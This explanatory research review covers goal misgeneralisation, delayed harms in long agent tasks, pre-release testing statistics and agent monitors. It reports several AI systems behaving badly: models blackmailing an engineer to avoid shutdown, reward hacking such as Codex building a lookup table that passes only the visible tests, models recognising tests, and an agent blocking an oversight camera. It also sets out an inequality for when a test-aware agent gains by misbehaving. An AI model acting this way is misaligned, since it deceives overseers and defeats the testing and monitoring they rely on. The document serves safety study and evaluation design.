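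Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The problem was harder to reduce in a maze game where the agent had learned to find cheese in the top right corner. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, although nothing in its training had determined whether colour or shape mattered.

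A success rate can hide this kind of error by making it look like partial success. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and went on past it, and its small lead may have come from being better at avoiding lava and monsters.

The experiment most relevant to delayed rewards is Keys and Chests. The agent earns a reward for opening a chest, and each chest uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained it with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys displayed in its inventory. Langosco and colleagues suggest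 that the agent may have learned to pursue keys because that goal is less sparse than opening chests but was correlated with it in training. Long tasks have many intermediate steps of this kind, such as passing a test.

Langosco and colleagues also needed a way to distinguish a wrong goal from plain incompetence. They compare two explanations of the agent's trajectory τ: that it came from a policy pursuing some objective (an "agent"), or from a policy pursuing none (a "device"). Goal misgeneralisation occurs when reward in the new situation is low and, on average,

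p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ).

In a simple grid, a policy that walked reliably to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being an agent. One that got stuck when its starting point moved had about a 7% probability.

In CoinRun, the agent's value estimates would not have revealed its goal. The critic, the component that predicts reward, gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The component that chooses actions had learned something different. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it, away from the positions the critic rated highest, in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

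### Episodes that stop too early

Shah, Varma and colleagues extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). Under their definition, the model's behaviour in the new situation fits some goal other than the intended one, but the model is still capable of the intended task there. "Capable" means that a little tuning would get it to do the task well. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

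One experiment changed only the length of the episode. In Monster Gridworld, the agent gets 1 point for an apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but destroy a monster on contact. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so shields are useful. Later the monsters are often gone, and then only apples are useful.

An agent trained on 25-step episodes and run for 200 steps kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and ate fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Its behaviour fell somewhere between the two goals, so it had not learned to value shields unconditionally. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agent.

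This is direct evidence that longer training episodes can prevent a goal error, though only in a small grid. The 100-step episodes helped because they included a monster-free phase. A trainer who knew that this phase mattered could presumably have started some short episodes there instead, but longer episodes, like the audit, don't require that knowledge.

In Tree Gridworld, the agent learns continuously, without episodes. It earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first it was so unskilled that chopping faster always increased its reward, so its experience was consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once it was competent, it usually cleared the forest and then went through a long stretch of almost no reward before it learned restraint. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees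 died out and the agent could never recover, because learning from the delayed harm was useless with no trees left to manage.

Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several models that all fit the training data and asking a person whenever the models disagree. For the migration, five separately trained agents could vote on the deletion, but all five might have learned the same wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues got the same misbehaviour with ten different random seeds, so ten CoinRun agents would have agreed on running past the coin.

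These experiments show that the failure can happen with a correct reward. They provide little evidence of how often it happens, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers designed many of the examples to produce it.

### Language-model agents

Shah and colleagues also found the pattern in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and in every example the computer first asked the user for their values. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked, "What's 6?"

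A more serious case arose in 2025, when Anthropic found that models from across the industry sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's own Claude 4 models did this. Safety training might have encouraged the behaviour by accident, or the behaviour might have spread from training for other skills. They concluded that it arose mainly because the vast majority of the data meant to make the models helpful, honest and harmless consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of an agent using tools. That data had been enough for chatbots, because "behave well in conversation" and "behave well" require the same replies in a chat, but the two goals required different actions when the model had tools and a task of its own.

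*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, examined what models learn when the reward has loopholes. Its four training games rewarded shortcuts such as complying only in test-like situations, copying text to raise an automatic score, overstating correctness and editing an exposed score field. Models often learned the shortcuts, and sometimes their ordinary performance scores stayed the same or improved.

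These aren't pure cases of goal misgeneralisation, because the fault began with the reward. But the study also checked whether the shortcuts carried over to other settings. Wide transfer would suggest that a model had learned a general aim of getting reward by any means, rather than an isolated habit. The study found "structured but limited" transfer, which falls between the two. In several cases, shortcuts a model had learned through reinforcement learning were harder to remove than those it had copied from another model's answers.

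An agent's written reasoning might show which goal it is pursuing when its commands don't, but this evidence is becoming less dependable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Long episodes and long-term aims

The company wants its data to be sound on day 180 as well as at hour 8, so the intended goal in the migration is a beyond-episode goal, meaning a goal about events after the last point that training can reward or penalise. Carlsmith worries about such goals because an agent with one could have a reason to behave well in training and pursue that goal later. He distinguishes two ways that a trainer who wants one beyond-episode goal might produce another.

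Carlsmith thinks that an agent may need more than a distant goal to scheme effectively. If its mind is "messy", rather than a general planning engine that accepts any goal, it also needs habits of attention, beliefs about the distant future and practice in reasoning about it. If the trainer uses month-long episodes, the agent would develop much of this anyway, so training would have less to add. More speculatively, the agent might also think more often about what happens after the episode, so its goals could come to concern those later events.

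He also has a "very hazy" intuition that an agent trained to care about the next month is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about the next five minutes. He isn't sure how to justify it. He wondered whether the shorter limit might be simpler to learn, but couldn't see why "five minutes" would be meaningfully simpler than "a month".

No experiment supports this argument. It's compatible with the Monster Gridworld result, where longer episodes corrected an error that showed up within them. Longer episodes could correct more errors of that kind and still make the agent more likely to care about something after the episode ends.

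In the other case, the trainer uses short episodes but wants an agent with long-term aims. At hour 8, an overseer judges whether the agent's work is likely to leave the company better off on day 180, and that judgement becomes the reward. The overseer's forecasts in the previous section could be used this way. Carlsmith describes the method as a deliberate attempt at goal misgeneralisation, because the reward doesn't depend on what happens on day 180. The trainer hopes the agent will come to care about something the reward never measured, but the agent might learn to please the overseer instead.

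If the method works, it deliberately creates a beyond-episode goal, and Carlsmith sees a risk of scheming even then. As with long episodes, the agent thinks about the future, but the overseer's time horizon, rather than the length of the episode, limits how far ahead the agent thinks.

The overseer's judgements are also likely to be noisier than real results, which makes it harder to tell which long-term goal they are teaching. Suppose two goals lead to results that differ by d on average, and the overseer's scores scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of σ. The difference in average scores reaches twice its standard error after about

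n = 8σ² / d²

attempts with each. For d = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, that is 200 attempts. With σ = 1 it is 800.

Random errors in an overseer's scores average out over many jobs, but errors caused by a blind spot do not. One agent might want the data to be sound for everyone who relies on it, while another might want only to spare the company losses. The second agent would drop a record that only a former customer needs. An overseer who can't see harm to former customers would give both agents the same score, however many jobs they do. Carlsmith gives the example of honesty, which a trainer might count on to prevent scheming without being able to tell whether the agent had learned it.

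He allows that if the overseer forecasts well and is hard to manipulate, an agent that simply pursues the long-term result should score as well as one that studies the overseer, or better, because it wastes no effort on studying it.

### Training against distant goals

Carlsmith's most basic argument against expecting beyond-episode goals is that training penalizes an agent for giving up reward within the episode to gain something later. However, the penalty applies only if the agent gives up reward to act on its distant goal. In the practice jobs without audit records, an agent that cared about day 180 would give up no reward, and neither would an agent that had a harmful long-term aim and was waiting for a better moment. If the jobs did include audit records and the reward stopped at hour 8, an agent that kept the records would lose an average of 0.1 reward per job, so the penalty would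 work against the intended long-term goal as well as harmful ones.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner gave another reply, arguing that agents trained with deep reinforcement learning won't primarily come to value their reward signal. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded behaviour. Rewarding an agent for picking up rubbish strengthens its routines for recognising, seeking and putting away rubbish, and the agent need not care about the reward itself.

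Carlsmith worries that an agent seeking reward within a month-long episode would help to seize control of the reward process. If Turner is right, such agents should be rare. But his account doesn't settle which of the three migration goals the agent learns. A reward for a successful job strengthens the routines that produced the commands, and those routines could belong to an agent that aims to pass tests, finish quickly or protect data.

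A participant in the discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* objected that Turner's claim can fail because of meta-learning. A model trained on many tasks can acquire its own learning procedure, which may adjust the model's behaviour to the rewards it observes. One of Shah and colleagues' experiments suggests that this doesn't happen automatically. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow a partner that knew the order. It also observed its past reward. When the researchers substituted a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept receiving penalties, even though it had the information it needed to correct itself.

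### Character from earlier training

A more hopeful reply concerns the first fraction in Bayes' rule, P(A)/P(B), the odds before the task training starts. By then, a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about how conscientious people work, which might favour keeping the data sound over passing the tests by any means. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* cites Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former AI safety researcher, who believes that pretraining gives models a fairly innate understanding of human values, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has written that models inherit many humanlike motivations from it. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), although he remained worried about future ones.

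Pretraining data also includes a lot of science fiction in which AI systems turn on people. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 fell back on expectations from such text when its safety training didn't cover the situation. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so the character it had learned may have been partly tied to the name.

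If that is the problem, developers can try to improve the character before or alongside the task training. Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of extra training data for Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model, when given fictional dilemmas, chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
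| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI avoids the harmful act | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training only on examples of the right action did little. This fits the problem of undetermined goals, because an AI could turn down a chance to blackmail someone for many reasons, and an explanation narrows down which one is being taught. In this experiment, the explanations were part of the answers because the researchers had switched off the model's separate reasoning.

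The advice data is the best evidence that good behaviour can carry over to situations unlike those in training. In those conversations the model advises a person facing a dilemma, whereas in the test the model faces the dilemma itself and can act. The advice-trained model also did best on a separate automated assessment of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas resembling the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

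Documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave and why, also helped. In another experiment, combining them with stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement from the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic reports a similar result from *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), where teaching a model the content of its behavioural specification improved how it generalised from later alignment training.

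But the reinforcement learning in Kutasov and colleagues' persistence test was aimed at making the model harmless. It didn't train the model on thousands of long jobs that rewarded only the result. They say they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it, and the migration with its reward at hour 8 is such an environment.

Seven months later, Lindsey was less encouraging about the same company's models, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be right. Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets, and most of the gain came from a few carefully written ones. When they left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to match its constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, almost as high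 as with no extra training. Success with one well-made dataset on one family of dilemmas doesn't imply that a character will hold in general. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* treats how far such measurements apply as a central research question.

For the database agent, the distance may be greater than it looks. Blackmail is obviously wrong, so a model that has learned to reason about ethics can easily tell that the situation calls for it. But deleting a batch of old records at step 40 looks like routine cleanup, so the agent's character would have to include the habit of asking who might need them. Training on thousands of jobs scored at hour 8 would have rewarded it for not asking.

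## Deciding what a test before release can rule out

Before releasing the migration agent, the developer can run it on jobs it wasn't trained on and look for harm. What the test can show depends on how long each run lasts, how many runs there are and what the tester checks.

Suppose two agents give the same commands up to hour 8, but one of them would start deleting records on day 180 if left running as the company's database assistant. A developer can't tell them apart with a test that ends at hour 8, however many times the test is run. The deletion at step 40 is easier to catch. The loss comes on day 180, but the records are already missing at hour 8, so a tester who looks for them will notice.

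### Counting clean runs

Suppose the agent does something harmful in a fraction p of jobs, and the test always catches it. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that n clean runs leave plausible, known as the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Agent-hours at 8 hours a run |
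|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 80 |
| 100 | 3% | 800 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 8,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 24,000 |

Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same assurance takes about 4,700 runs. Even with that assurance, a company with 10,000 migrations a year could have nearly ten harmful ones. To be confident that N jobs will produce fewer than one harmful job on average, a developer needs about 3N clean runs, so a widely used agent would have to be tested on more jobs than it does in use.

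The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the jobs the agent will do after release. Repeating a job provides less evidence than trying a new one. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and failed every time on another third. If the migration agent is as consistent, 3,000 runs on 30 databases amount to little more than 30 tests, which rule out only a failure rate above about 10%. And if one customer database in 50 contains old audit records, a random sample of 100 databases has a 13% chance of including none of these.

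### Getting round the 180-day wait

Most tests miss some of the harm. If a test catches only a fraction s of harmful runs, the chance that a run is both harmful and caught is ps, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(sn).

A test that ends at hour 8 and checks only whether the migration passed cannot detect the deletion (s = 0), so no number of runs can put a bound on the deletion rate. Waiting for the real audit raises s to 0.2, because an auditor asks for the records in one out of five cases. The developer would then need 15,000 runs to rule out a deletion rate above 1 in 1,000.

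With enough computers, all 15,000 could run at once, but the test would still take 180 days. By then the model may be out of date. For example, METR published its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025. A 180-day test that began that day would have ended on 18 May 2026, after METR had published estimates for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4.

The quickest way to avoid the wait is to check an intermediate state, here whether the audit records are still present and unchanged at hour 8. This catches nearly every deletion, so 3,000 runs of 8 hours are enough. However, it works only if the tester knows that audit records matter. A tester who doesn't could list every difference between the old and new databases and ask for a reason for each. But a migration changes a great deal on purpose, so the list would be long, and it would omit anything the agent did outside the databases, such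 as saving a password in a shared folder.

Speeding up the clock needs less foresight. The tester copies the company's systems, moves the date forward and runs six months of scheduled work in an afternoon. If the quarterly report depends on a database index that the agent removed, the report fails during the test. This only works for harms triggered by the date or by scheduled work, because changing the date doesn't bring in six months of new customers or prompt a call from an auditor.

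A simulation can include the auditor. Simulated audits are easier to use in a test than in training, because in training their frequency determines the size of the penalty and so has to be about right. In a test, the auditor can ask for the records every time, which raises s from 0.2 to nearly 1 and reduces the runs needed from 15,000 to 3,000. The test still can't detect any harm that the simulation's designers left out.

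These checks mostly show the later effects of what the agent did in the first eight hours. To learn how the agent itself would behave in month six, the tester has to keep it running through simulated months, and the result is weak evidence if the agent can tell that the months aren't real.

### An agent that recognises the test

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) points out that all evaluation assumes an AI's behaviour in a test is informative about its behaviour in use. It gives an example from Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 correctly recognised that it was being tested and decided against misbehaving. People do something similar in job interviews, according to *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025), which also cites how industrial products have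 behaved under test.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a short article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that because of this problem, some systems should not be built at all. They are concerned with long-term planning agents, especially reinforcement-learning agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people do.

1. An advanced AI has the objective of maximising its reward, and people may at some point withhold that reward.
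2. The AI therefore has a strong incentive to take people out of the loop if it gets the opportunity.
3. Long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control, whether or not they learned by reinforcement.
4. Testing a sufficiently capable agent of this kind is unlikely to reveal these tendencies.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Their proposals include mandatory reporting and controls on production.

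The argument depends most on the fourth premise. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, describes it as the dilemma of how to find out whether an AI would bypass human control without giving it the chance to do so. The test is dangerous if the chance is real, but a capable agent may notice if it is fake. In the formula above, s is then the share of tests that the agent mistakes for real use, and it falls towards zero as the agent gets better at recognising tests.

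How good would the agent have to be? Suppose it gains G by misbehaving in real use, loses L if it does so in a test, and puts the chance that its situation is real at q. Misbehaving pays on average only if

qG > (1 − q)L, or q > L/(G + L).

Let G be what the agent gains by acting on a real opportunity, and L what it loses if it is caught in a test. If G is 99 times L, the agent should act whenever it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that the opportunity is real, so a convincing test would catch it easily. But an agent that can wait loses much more when it is caught, because it also gives up every later opportunity. If L equals G, it should act only if it is more than 50% sure, and if L is 99 times G, only if it is more than 99% sure. Agents that plan over the long term lose little by waiting, so Cohen and colleagues' argument is stronger for them than for AI systems in general.

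One reply is to make real use resemble a test. The developer could release the migration agent to a few customers first, keep full backups and log every command. The agent would then gain little by recognising which jobs were real, because misbehaviour would be caught and reversed in either case. This works well for deleted records, but not for an agent that can disable the backups. *Position* also warns that testing for the most extreme risks in a real environment could do irreversible harm.

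Testers can also look beyond behaviour, for example at a model's written reasoning. Claude 3.7 gave itself away there, apparently without realising that anyone would read it, but *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* cautions that future systems may realise their reasoning could be read.

Turner's argument that trained agents won't primarily value their reward would undercut the first premise. It has little effect on the third, since an agent with almost any long-term goal could have reason to avoid being corrected. The *Science* article's argument depends on training producing such goals, which is still uncertain.

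If no test could show that a capable agent is safe, a ban might never end. But researchers can test parts of the argument on weaker agents. They can measure how often models recognise tests, and whether agents interfere with oversight when doing so increases their reward, as the agent in Camera Dropbox did by blocking the camera. This evidence is indirect, and it would be most useful if it showed how these behaviours change as agents become more capable.

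*Position* instead proposes basing regulation on the sequences of actions that an agent carries out autonomously. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* recommends a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own, and could also serve as a guardrail on agents.

The argument has little bearing on an agent that deletes records because it thinks they are junk. That agent has no reason to hide the deletions, so a check at hour 8 will catch them. The argument is strong for an agent that plans far better than its testers, and clean runs would be weak evidence that such an agent is safe. A regulator who accepted the argument would need some way to tell how close an agent was to planning that well.

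### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known measure of how well agents handle long tasks is METR's time horizon. METR gives an agent a set of software tasks and estimates how long each one takes a human expert, usually by paying experts to do it. It then fits a curve for the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

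where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, one of the original paper's main authors described the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that AI can replace with a 50% success rate. An agent with a 12-hour horizon hasn't necessarily worked for 12 hours, because agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon measures difficulty, so we can infer very little from it about what an agent would do if it ran for 180 days.

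Fifty per cent is also a low standard for a database migration. If β is 1, an agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on 3-hour tasks and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 7 minutes. METR can't measure the 99% horizon directly. The January note estimates that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, which is what the 3/n rule gives for a 1% failure rate. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%, because if 2% were broken, no agent could score above 98% and every agent's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

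According to the January note, the estimates rose about sixfold in nine months. That is a doubling every three and a half months, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at around 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

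The intervals are wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Its suite had about 230 tasks in March 2026, and none took a person more than 30 hours. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. In November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about the human times hardly affects the trend, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

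Equal proportional increases in the horizon may not mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

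METR published a larger update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

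OpenAI's records of its own research work support the same conclusion. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that by October 2026, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues from such data that METR-based forecasts greatly overestimate what agents can do in real work. OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that agents can have a long time horizon on tidy, self-contained tasks and still fail often on messier ones.

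For delayed harm, how the tasks are scored matters more than any of this. METR's tasks have clear success criteria that a computer can check at the end, and under that scoring the migration agent would raise its measured horizon by deleting the records. METR looks for reward hacking, and reviewers can rescore a run, but only if they recognise the deletion as a hack. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* also quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of its tasks punish mistakes. A capability test can show that an agent is able to finish the migration, but it doesn't measure whether the agent leaves the company better off.

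### Marking the point of no return

A benchmark can instead record when danger first becomes visible and when it's too late to stop. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors, which are models that watch another agent work and decide at each turn whether to interrupt it. Each of the 1,139 recorded runs is labeled with an earliest-signal turn, when the first observable sign of risk appears, and a trigger turn, when carrying on would lead to irreversible harm. A monitor should interrupt at or after the earliest-signal turn and before the trigger turn.

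One of the benchmark's examples resembles the migration. The environment's output shows that some files are tagged as critical assets, and the agent later bypasses a confirmation step and deletes them in a batch. In the migration, the first mark might be step 35, where a table's description includes a requirement that the company keep it for seven years, and the second is the deletion at step 40. The benchmark can therefore test for a harm that appears on day 180 without waiting for it, as long as whoever labels the run knows why the deletion matters.

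DeepSeek-R1, a language model, generated the runs by playing an agent that put efficiency ahead of safety. Two other models labelled the runs, and people who checked the labels agreed with them 90.4% of the time. Sun and colleagues tested 16 monitors on the runs. To count as perfect, an interruption had to fall between the two marks and identify the type of risk.

| Monitor | Perfect | Too early | Too late |
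|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.7% | 31.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.4% | 31.7% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.8% | 64.3% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 16 | 28.2% | 46.6% | 0.4% |

The low rate of late interruptions is less reassuring than it looks. Every run in the benchmark leads to a hazard, so a monitor that stopped every agent on the first turn would never be late. Nearly half of the runs ended before there was any sign of risk, and a company whose migrations stopped that often would probably switch the monitor off. (Stronger models than these are now available, and they may do better.)

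Some monitors also seem to have reacted to alarming words. Sun and colleagues replaced words such as "transfer" and "knife" with neutral ones and counted how many premature interruptions moved into the right window. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 115 did, compared with 27 for QwQ-32B, which had interrupted too early almost as often. Monitors did worst on procedural safety gaps, where they interrupted in time and named the specific risk in at most 32.6% of cases. A routine command to remove old records contains few alarming words, so a monitor would have to work out the danger from what the records are for.

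*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor to do that kind of forecasting. In one example, an agent is about to update a graphics driver so that it can train a model. Nothing about the command looks unsafe by itself, but the update would break a lighting program that the agent had set up earlier.

Their monitor, Vanguard, first writes a summary of what it expects to happen next and then uses it to judge whether the run is safe. In training, the judgement earns reward for matching a safety label, and the forecast earns

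(1 − λ) × (similarity to what happened next) + λ × (average reward of the judgements based on it).

With λ at 0.5, accuracy and usefulness count equally. The training data came from simulated runs, cut off at important decisions. GPT-5.5 labelled the 75,180 resulting examples as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe.

Across four benchmarks, attacks or unsafe actions succeeded an average of 39.7% of the time with no monitor, 23.0% with six existing defences and 7.1% with Vanguard. The rate fell most on LPS-Bench, which tests long-term planning by agents that operate a computer, from 84.2% with no monitor to 7.5% with Vanguard. The best existing defence reduced it to 32.3%. On the one benchmark that also measured ordinary work, agents completed 68% of their tasks both with Vanguard and with no monitor.

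Much of the gain comes from the forecasts. On the three benchmarks used for this comparison, the average rate was 12.3% when the trained monitor judged without writing a forecast and 7.2% when it wrote one. The rate fell to 5.2% when the monitor was given a summary of what actually happened next.

Xiong and colleagues also limited how much of each run the monitor could see.

| Share of the run visible | Average over three benchmarks | LPS-Bench alone |
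|---|---|---|
| 25% | 28.0% | 49.8% |
| 50% | 17.5% | 27.9% |
| 75% | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| 100% | 7.2% | 7.5% |

It is therefore much harder to give a warning early in a run than late. In a 400-step migration, the deletion happens a tenth of the way through, when the monitor has even less information than in the first row.

The length of Vanguard's training recordings also limits its forecasts. It learned from summaries of the rest of each recorded run, so it couldn't learn about an audit on day 180 from a recording that stops at hour 8. It might still predict the loss from what its underlying model has learned about audits. To train it on the connection directly, the developer would need recordings that continue to the audit, or a simulator whose designers had thought to include an auditor.

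## Checking whether longer tasks have hidden more errors

Training on longer tasks could change how often an agent goes wrong, and it could also change how many of its errors a test before release would miss. If a fraction e of jobs contain an error and the test catches a fraction s of those, then

hidden errors = e × (1 − s).

The argument for longer episodes is that they lower e by letting more late losses count against a wrong goal. But e can fall while hidden errors rise. Suppose longer episodes cut e from 4% to 2%, but the test then caught only 50% of errors instead of 90%. Hidden errors would rise from 0.4% of jobs to 1%.

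A developer could measure this directly by training two copies of a model to the same level of skill, one on short episodes and one on long ones, giving both the same test, and following their jobs until the late harms appeared. If the test missed 50% of one copy's errors and 70% of the other's, the developer would need about 46 errors from each copy for the difference between the two rates to be twice its standard error. If 2% of jobs had errors, that would take about 2,300 jobs per copy.

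None of the studies below ran this experiment. Shah and colleagues came close when they varied episode length in Monster Gridworld, but they measured how the agents behaved, not whether a test would have caught the error. Most of the other evidence comes from models that had already been trained, working on tasks of different lengths.

### Bigger programs, bigger gaps

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a passing set of tests can miss. Coding agents were given 30 programming tasks, with reference solutions ranging from about 1,500 lines of code for a parser for JSON, a common data format, to about 110,000 lines for an operating-system kernel.

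For each task, the agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks a single feature. The researchers hold back another set that combines the same features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test does all three in one query. The specification already requires these combinations, and the reference solution passes both sets. The result is

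gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whatever the size of the task, but the gap between their visible and held-out pass rates grew with size. The gap's 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, or about 50 points from the smallest task to the largest. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000, where a program passed every visible test and no held-out ones. Size still predicts the gap in any single run poorly, because it accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

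Some of this growth may come from having fewer tests per line of code. Tasks under 10,000 lines average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code, or one test per 96 lines. Those over 25,000 lines average 54 tests for 45,600 lines, or one per 844. Zhao and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that connections between a program's parts multiply much faster than tests of its separate features. A company that used the same 50 tests for an eight-hour migration and a month-long one would also test the longer one less thoroughly.

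Zhao and colleagues call the difference a "reward hacking gap", but it also includes failures of skill. The clearest case of reward hacking came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on a task to write a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and looked them up there. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software managing the run kept the version that scored higher on the visible tests, which was the table.

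Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Much more often, the agent wrote each feature separately, and the pieces didn't share the information they needed to work together. For this reason, one database program passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. The agent may have had no incentive to connect the pieces, or may not have known how.

Another experiment helps separate these explanations. The researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the held-out tests unchanged. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do the work when its score depended on it. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks, which suggests that the agent lacked the skill for them.

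Stronger models also had smaller gaps, as one would expect if lack of skill were a large part of the problem, but no model's gap disappeared. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of about 43 to 48 points with Claude Opus 4.6.

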